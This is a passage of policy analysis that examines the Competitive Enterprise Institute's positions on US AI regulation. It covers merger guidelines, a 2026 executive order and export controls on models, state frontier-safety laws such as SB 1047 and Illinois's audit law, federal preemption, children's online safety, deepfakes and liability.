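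The federal rules that CEI most wants to change are about competition. In *CEI comments on Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence*, sent to the White House science office in 2025, Alex Reinauer and Melugin asked the antitrust agencies to review their 2023 merger guidelines. The guidelines lowered the market concentration at which the agencies presume that a merger is harmful. The agencies measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage market share and adding up the results. A market of five equal firms scores 2,000, which is highly concentrated under the 2023 guidelines but was not under the previous ones. Reinauer and Melugin argue that investors fund startups partly because a larger company might buy them.

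The CEI authors also want new guidance on when competitors may work together, and they mention AI safety and security as areas where companies need clarity. The agencies withdrew the old guidelines in December 2024 without replacing them. The suggestion is useful for anyone who hopes private governance will work, because companies that fear an antitrust case may be reluctant to agree on safety standards.

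CEI opposes licensing because it would help large firms gain ground, but supports mergers that would do the same, so it isn't against concentration as such. Crews would answer that a company can lose a position it won in the market, while a government barrier keeps rivals out. That view is coherent, but it makes CEI an unreliable ally for people whose main worry about licensing is the power of big technology companies.

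### Misalignment by design

AI researchers use “alignment” to mean getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers intend. In *Welcome to the Machine*, Crews (2026) expects a government that funds, regulates, buys from and partly owns AI companies to make their products serve political ends. He calls this “misalignment by design” and considers it a greater danger than AI that goes wrong by accident.

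Crews was responding to *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, which OpenAI published in April 2026. OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund to give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, and extra welfare payments that would start when measures of economic disruption crossed a set level and stop when conditions improved. It also proposed shifting taxes from wages towards profits and capital gains, and setting clear limits on how governments use AI. Crews welcomes the limits but sees most of the rest as an excuse to enlarge the welfare state. He doubts that temporary benefits would ever end, although Congress let the extra unemployment benefits of the pandemic expire in 2021.

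Crews worries even more about public ownership. In CEI's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI*, he notes that Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a 50 per cent public stake in major AI companies, and that Trump, whose administration had already taken a stake in Intel, liked the basic idea. Crews writes that sharing in profits “inevitably” leads a government to share in decisions. That is too strong, because a fund could hold shares without votes. But even without votes, a government that needed AI profits to pay for benefits would have a reason to protect its companies from new competitors and to be lenient with them on safety.

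The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic supports Crews's argument better than the Intel case does. According to the Center for American Progress, the Defense Department moved to label Anthropic a “supply chain risk” after the company tried to negotiate the terms of a contract for classified work. OpenAI signed its own contract a day after the government acted against Anthropic. Court rulings have since been mixed, but the dispute shows how a large customer can pressure a developer without issuing any regulation.

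### Crews's remedies

Crews returned to the subject in September 2026 in a two-part CEI article, *Misalignment by design*. Most of the remedies in the June paper and this article limit the government, and few would do much about a private developer's mistakes.

| Remedy | Effect on abuse by government | Effect on private accidents and misuse |
|---|---|---|
| End subsidies for favoured technologies and federal direction of private AI | Strong | Little |
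| Reduce agencies' use of AI and ban it in warrantless surveillance | Strong | Little |
| Limit the government's promises to cover contractors' losses | Some | Some, among contractors |
| Rely on private insurance and contracts | Little | Some |
| Rely on liability law | Little | Some, mostly through fear of lawsuits |
| Free power and data networks from political control | Some | Little |

The limits on government deserve support even from people who favour safety rules. Limits on surveillance, for example, matter because AI makes it cheap to monitor millions of people. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* describes a wider debate about how the law should constrain the executive branch's use of AI, including in autonomous weapons and intelligence work. But none of these limits would stop a private company's AI agent from breaking into someone else's computers,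 or a criminal from using a model to plan an attack.

Crews relies on liability and insurance to deal with those dangers. The American Enterprise Institute's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* gives a fuller defence of lawsuits, which reveal case by case what causes harm and let industry standards develop from experience. Lawsuits could work well for frequent, moderate harms, but they work badly when the damage could exceed everything the company owns. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company can lose at most $50 billion, so its own expected loss is only $500 million. It has no financial reason to spend $1 billion on a precaution that would remove the whole risk. Insurance leaves a similar gap, because insurers cap their payouts and a company can buy too little cover.

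Crews writes that it is “arguably true that we have been negligent” in developing liability law for harmful new technologies, and he partly blames existing regulation. He then returns to the subject of government power without saying who should pay when an AI agent causes damage, what a victim would have to prove, or whether developers must carry insurance. This omission seriously weakens his case because liability is his main alternative to regulation.

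He blames regulation for brittle energy networks and cites the 2021 ransomware attack that shut the Colonial Pipeline, a major fuel supply line on the East Coast. That example also weakens his argument, because Colonial was a private company and federal cybersecurity guidelines for pipelines were voluntary until after the attack.

His infrastructure proposals go well beyond faster permits for data centres. In the second part of the September article, he calls for privately owned and user-owned networks, and an end to the exclusive franchises that give one utility control of an area. Letting a data centre build its own power supply could relieve the public grid. Competing power lines are harder to justify because duplicating them is expensive, and he doesn't estimate the cost. In its agenda for Congress, CEI more modestly asks lawmakers not to tax or broadly restrict AI's use of electricity.

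Crews also claims that political factions want to control data centres, not stop them. He gives no evidence for this, and some people who oppose a data centre near their homes do want to stop it.

### The June 2026 order and the withdrawn models

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary programme for frontier models and expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing. In CEI's *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*, Crews praised the rejection of licensing but worried that officials would pick “trusted partners” and turn voluntary cooperation into “an unofficial system of AI governance”. Melugin said the order “wisely stops short” of mandatory licensing but left plenty of room for future overreach.

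Their worry proved justified ten days later, when the Commerce Department placed Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models under export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. The public lost access to both models. On 26 June OpenAI said that it was limiting its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request. In July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the “green light” for a broad launch. Officials reportedly finished the details of the voluntary programme in early August but still had not published them by mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted that outsiders didn't know which models it covered.

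People with very different politics said this amounted to licensing. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complained that nobody knew what had made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that a supposedly voluntary programme had become mandatory approval. In the R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), Adam Thierer said the administration's priority appeared to be “taking down Anthropic”.

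They were formally wrong, because no law required developers to apply for approval and OpenAI had agreed to a request, but they had a good case in practice. OpenAI had just seen the government take a competitor's models off the market, so it had strong reason to agree. Developers had to wait for permission, which is the main burden of a licence, and had no published standards to meet. This is also a clear example of what Crews calls regulatory dark matter. Yet neither part of his September article mentions the export controls, and in his article on public stakes in AI companies he wrote that the debate over whether to license or restrict AI was “already becoming obsolete”.

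The episode exposes a weakness in CEI's position. As CEI wished, Congress had created no licensing system or AI agency, but the administration still controlled which models the public could use. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on dangerous models, subject to public disclosure and court review. Mark and Scher (2025) warn in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* that the Constitution places significant limits on any licensing law. But those limits would also protect developers, who have little to appeal when an official only makes a request.

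Crews would prefer to forbid the government from directing private AI at all. Such a ban would have kept Mythos and Fable on the market. But there were fears that Mythos could help hackers, and the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against it may have been legitimate. CEI says in its agenda that national security agencies will often be best equipped to deal with “bad actors”. If so, someone in government needs the power to act when a model would give bad actors a serious weapon, and CEI has not said what that power should be or who should check it.

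## State AI laws and federal preemption

In 2024 California nearly enacted SB 1047, a safety bill for the most expensive AI models by State Senator Scott Wiener. Congress had passed no such law. The version that Broughel reviewed required developers to assess each model for “hazardous capabilities”, certify every year that it was safe, be able to shut it down, and report safety incidents to a new state body. California's attorney general could seek penalties of up to 30 per cent of a model's development cost, or $30 million for a $100 million model.

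Broughel argued in Forbes in June 2024 that the bill would do little about existential risk. He divided that risk into accidents, in which an AI system escapes human control, and deliberate misuse by terrorists or hostile states. He thought safety assessments would miss many accidents because the science of alignment is immature. He also warned that a shutdown switch could create a new danger, since hackers might use it against an AI system that ran the power grid. He wrote that the bill did “almost nothing” about misuse, because terrorists don't obey safety laws and many of them live outside California. He wanted the military, intelligence agencies and police to deal with that threat.

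His point about misuse overlooks that the bill regulated developers. A terrorist can use a model only after a developer has built and released it. If the developer discovers in testing that the model can help design a pathogen, it can fix the model or hold it back, whether or not the terrorist respects California law. Brice (2024), in *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger*, described cyberattacks and biological weapons as the bill's main targets. Broughel is right, though, that California could do little about a model that someone publishes abroad.

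Broughel's argument about accidents is more convincing, but it supports part of the bill. If testing can't find every problem, it matters more that a developer can shut down a model and must report incidents. Broughel thought the shutdown and reporting rules made the most sense. Two years later, OpenAI took months to disclose some serious incidents.

Supporters thought critics had exaggerated the burden. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio called the bill a “bare minimum” in *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers* (Bengio, 2024). Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) said opponents had misdescribed which developers it covered and how far the shutdown duty went. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), amendments had limited key requirements to models “controlled by the developer”. This helped open-source developers because they can't switch off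 other people's copies. *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* (Weil, 2024) argued for a tougher law that would make frontier developers pay for harm their models cause, even if they had been careful.

The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Lovely's *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* quotes Newsom's warning that smaller, specialised models might prove “equally or even more dangerous” than those the bill covered. Any threshold based on cost has this weakness, but it is a better reason to widen a law than to have none.

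### Three similar laws

California then passed a narrower law, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, and New York passed the RAISE Act. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with the first state law to require outside audits, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. All three laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and put heavier duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). They also define "catastrophic risk" in nearly the same words.

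An Illinois law will require the leading AI developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a weapon or escaping its developer's control. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that auditors will check each company against its own plan. A company with a weak plan could pass. The law takes effect in January 2027, and the audits start a year later. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the first fine would be at most 0.2 per cent of that revenue.

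Melugin wants Congress to override “most state AI regulation”, which would probably include these laws. It is less clear whether Crews's phrase, “over-regulation by the states”, covers them. The laws are a useful test of CEI's case because they are modest, resemble each other, and exempt small companies from the heaviest duties.

### The case for overriding the states

In the blog post *A light in the darkness*, CEI welcomed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation. The post argued that AI is obviously interstate commerce, which the Constitution lets Congress regulate. It counted about 1,000 state AI bills "enacted or pending" and warned that compliance costs would hold American companies back in competition with China. It also doubted that state lawmakers, or perhaps anyone, could predict how the technology would develop.

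CEI is right that Congress can preempt state AI laws, but until it does, states can usually regulate interstate business. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law that sets housing standards for pigs whose pork is sold in the state, although nearly all of that pork came from other states. Crews writes in CEI's *Trump's AI plan clears the field — then occupies it* that states “lack the authority to impede interstate commerce”. That goes further than the courts, which mainly strike down state laws that favour local businesses or impose a burden clearly out of proportion to the benefit.

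The cost of complying with state AI laws depends more on how much the enacted laws differ than on the count of 1,000 bills, because a pending bill costs a company almost nothing and most never pass. Suppose a startup spends $100,000 complying with the first state's law. Its total would be $345,000 if each of the other 49 states copied that law and added only $5,000 in paperwork, but just over $3 million if each wrote a different law that cost $60,000 to comply with.

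The three frontier laws look much alike. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes them as "essentially a national framework", though Levi and colleagues call state AI laws an emerging "patchwork". CEI's argument is stronger for laws about how ordinary businesses use AI, which vary more and can affect a small employer.

Alliance for the Future's *Why We Signed the Coalition Letter on Federal AI Preemption* argues that inconsistent state rules burden small firms most, as Broughel argues about licensing. Melugin signed the same letter, Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026), for CEI in January 2026. It asked for temporary and targeted preemption, a smaller request than the ten-year ban.

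Melugin says in CEI's *AI Executive Order preempts state regulation, promotes US competitiveness* that American companies need preemption to compete with China. This argument is strong only if state laws noticeably slow those companies. Publishing a safety plan and reporting incidents is unlikely to do that to a company with billions in revenue. A state law that kept hospitals or factories from using AI could do more damage. Crews gives China less weight and thinks the United States should let China waste money on subsidies.

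### A moratorium, a federal standard and an executive order

CEI welcomed a moratorium in the House's 2025 budget bill. R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* explains that it would have stopped states and cities from enforcing laws that specifically target AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. In the Senate, Ted Cruz tied the moratorium to $500 million in broadband money, so states could keep their AI laws if they gave up the funds. Negotiators later cut the moratorium from ten years to five, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The margin overstates the opposition, because Cruz himself voted for removal after a compromise collapsed.

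After Congress also left preemption out of its annual defence bill, Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and made states with “onerous” laws ineligible for some broadband funds. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), replied that a president has no authority to “eliminate” state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). He is right, because an order can direct federal officials to sue, but a judge decides whether the Constitution or an existing federal law overrides the state law.

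In March 2026 the administration again sought legislation from Congress, publishing the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a list of recommendations with no legal force. The White House wants Congress to stop states from regulating AI development and from penalising developers when someone else uses their models illegally. States would keep their general laws against fraud and harm to children and consumers, their zoning powers, and control over their own use of AI. The White House also opposes creating a new federal body to regulate AI.

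| Measure | Who has to act | Effect on state AI laws | New federal duties for developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium | Congress | States can't enforce the covered laws until it expires | None |
| Federal standard that sets a ceiling | Congress | Federal rules replace state rules on the same subject | Yes |
| Federal standard that sets a floor | Congress | Stricter state rules survive | Yes |
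| Executive order | The president | None directly, but officials can sue states or withhold some money | None from an order like the 2025 one |

Congress can also combine these measures. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states from regulating model development for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Their later FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. But in November Trahan called for a floor, which would let more protective state laws stand. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, which makes a floor more likely and the version CEI wants less likely.

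Melugin wanted Congress to turn the December order into law. Crews was more worried, and wrote in CEI's *Trump's AI order* that the order “does not so much deregulate AI as federalize it”. He accepted the broadband condition as a stopgap but wanted to end the broadband programme. In his response to the March framework, he called preemption “urgent” but “only half the job”, the other half being a federal law that bars most federal regulation of AI.

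Despite the order, states were increasingly regulating AI six months after Trump signed it, according to the Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations. Some are forging ahead* (2026).

### What preemption would remove

If Congress did everything Crews wants, neither the federal government nor the states could write most AI rules. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the 2025 moratorium would have blocked most state AI laws without supplying a federal replacement. It concluded that universal preemption was probably unnecessary for now, though it favoured some first federal steps. Laws against fraud and other harms would still apply under preemption, so Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen exaggerated when he argued in Common Dreams that it would leave almost “no US regulation of AI at all”. But Congress has passed no general law requiring frontier developers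 to report an escaped agent or submit to an audit, so preemption would leave a large gap in frontier safety.

Deregulation by preemption has a precedent. LawAI points to the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, in which Congress barred states from regulating airlines' “rates, routes, or services” and reduced federal regulation of them too. The Act is a good example for CEI because it relied on competition to help passengers. But the Federal Aviation Administration continued to regulate airline safety, and no agency has an equivalent role for frontier AI.

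A federal law that only bans state AI laws might also fail in court. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that Congress can't order states not to legislate, and that a preemption law has to regulate private parties or give them rights. The Court accepted the airline law because it gave airlines a right to operate free of certain state rules. Congress could probably write an AI moratorium the same way.

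Preemption would also stop states from trying different rules. Carnegie thinks state experiments with transparency rules may be valuable in the near term, and RealClearMarkets' *Let the States Teach the Federal Government How to Regulate AI* (2025) makes a broader case for state experiments. Illinois's audits could show what an audit costs, whether enough qualified auditors exist and whether they find anything. Broughel wants this kind of evidence before he accepts a safety rule. But comparing accident rates in Illinois and Texas would reveal little about whether audits work, because developers sell the same models nationwide, and if audits make a model safer, people in both states benefit.

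Some conservatives object to federal preemption on principle. The Washington Examiner's *Federalism doesn't end with artificial intelligence* argues that a movement committed to local control should apply it to AI. RealClearMarkets notes that Cruz complained in 2016 that the Obama administration was using federal money to "blackmail" states into adopting school standards, and that he later did something similar with broadband money.

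Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, led the effort to defeat the moratorium, according to Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*. But in March 2026 she released her own 391-page draft of “one federal rulebook”. She seems to have objected less to preemption than to the lack of federal rules. That is a problem for Crews, who thinks her rulebook could be as dangerous as the state laws it would replace. Public opinion is also against him, with 80 per cent of American adults wanting the government to keep AI safety and data security rules even if development slows, according to a Gallup survey cited in CSIS's *Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership*.

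### Crews and “competitive federalism”

In June 2026 Crews listed preempting state over-regulation among the "practical reforms" that would help the country adapt to AI. In the second part of his CEI article, in September, he wrote that the right framework "remains competitive federalism", along with liability and ordinary law, and "not preemptive national command-and-control". Competitive federalism lets states adopt different laws and compete for people and businesses, who can move if they dislike the rules. Taken literally, it produces the patchwork of state laws that CEI wants Congress to prevent.

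In December 2025, Crews had acknowledged an “unavoidable tension” between protecting interstate commerce and letting states experiment with policy. He thought “clean preemption”, with no new federal powers attached, would be best but was probably unattainable. He also warned that federal rules could be worse than some state ones, “especially when borders can still be crossed”. His two statements are compatible if he wants Congress to block certain state laws without creating new federal powers.

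The best test for choosing those laws is whether a company can avoid them by leaving the state. A hospital chain that dislikes one state's rules on medical AI can expand in another. But a frontier developer that moves from California to Texas still has to follow California's law if it serves customers in California, and few developers can give up a market that large. Competition between states therefore works better for local uses of AI than for model development. The White House draws roughly this line in its March framework, and Crews could adopt it without contradiction.

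But the line would stop states from regulating frontier safety, and Crews doesn't want Washington to regulate it either. That would leave insurance, contracts and liability, and liability comes mostly from state law. The White House also wants to stop states from penalising developers for other people's crimes. If courts applied that to lawsuits for damages, a company whose careless safeguards helped a criminal attack a hospital might owe the victims nothing. In his response to the framework, Crews criticises new “liability exposure” for developers but doesn't discuss this clause, which could remove much of his alternative to regulation.

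Melugin's position is easier to defend because she wants a single national approach and can accept some federal rules to get it. She and Crews could reasonably disagree about a bill like the June draft, which would give companies the relief from state laws that she wants in return for the kind of new federal duties he fears.

### Discrimination, children, deepfakes and liability

Colorado's 2024 AI Act was an early target of the administration's campaign against state laws. It required companies to take reasonable care that AI systems used in decisions such as hiring and lending did not discriminate unlawfully. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and the court blocked it three days later (Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*).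 In May the governor signed a replacement based on giving people notice. Broadband Breakfast reports that no court had ruled on the suits by then. Federal pressure can therefore change a state's law without settling whether federal law preempts it.

CEI generally prefers to rely on existing law, which already prohibits discrimination in hiring, whether by a manager or a computer. But this discrimination is hard to detect. If a system rejects 60 per cent of qualified women and 40 per cent of qualified men, each woman sees only her own rejection, so someone has to test the system across many applicants to find the pattern. EPIC complains that Colorado's new law removes “many important safety and testing requirements”, which is a real loss for detecting discrimination.

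CEI opposes federal as well as state rules on children's safety. It criticised the KIDS Act, which the House passed, for encouraging age verification and dictating product design, and said the bill would harm access to “protected speech”. Crews calls another bill, the Kids Online Safety Act, a “household surveillance measure”. CEI has also published a free-market case for using chatbots in mental health care.

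The free-speech argument is that a website can't identify children without checking adults too, so people may have to give up their anonymity to read something lawful. Companies facing penalties for vaguely defined harms may also remove anything risky, including useful discussion of suicide or sex. Crews adds that each administration will inherit these powers from the last, and that a rule written against bias could help a later administration censor its opponents.

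The best reply is that a state can regulate what a product does without choosing which opinions people may hear. Gulf Today's *AI needs rules and states can't be forced to wait* (2026) cites several suicides in its case against unsafe chatbots. A law could bar a chatbot from encouraging a teenager's suicide and require it to offer a crisis line, without regulating what it says about politics. In 2025, at an early stage of a case over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. This reply works for narrow safety rules but not for every age check. It also has some support from the White House, which wants services likely to attract minors to reduce the risk of self-harm.

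Election deepfakes are harder to regulate because they are often political speech. A fake video of a candidate may be satire, and officials who can remove it have an interest in the election. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law that made large platforms block deceptive election deepfakes. The judge ruled that the law was preempted by Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from most liability for what users post. So existing federal law already preempts some state AI rules. A narrower law, such as one against faked recordings that send voters to the wrong polling place, would be easier to defend, and a lawsuit after the election would come too late to help those voters. Crews considers the NO FAKES Act, a federal bill about copies of people's voices and likenesses, "premature".

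Crews also opposes dismantling Section 230. But the law fits chatbots poorly, because it protects a company from liability for other people's words, and a chatbot's words come from the company's own model. If courts decline to extend the law to chatbots, ordinary lawsuits could become a serious check on developers, as Crews says he wants.

CEI prefers ordinary law, such as consumer protection, to new AI rules, but its reaction to a recent case against Meta suggests that it might not welcome the results. In October 2026 a New Mexico court ordered Meta to pay $25 billion under the state's consumer-protection law over public statements about its content moderation and data practices. In CEI's *New Mexico's infinite money glitch* (2026), Reinauer attacks the penalty on free-speech grounds. He may be right that it is excessive, but a law against misleading customers can't replace new AI rules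 unless companies sometimes lose expensive cases.
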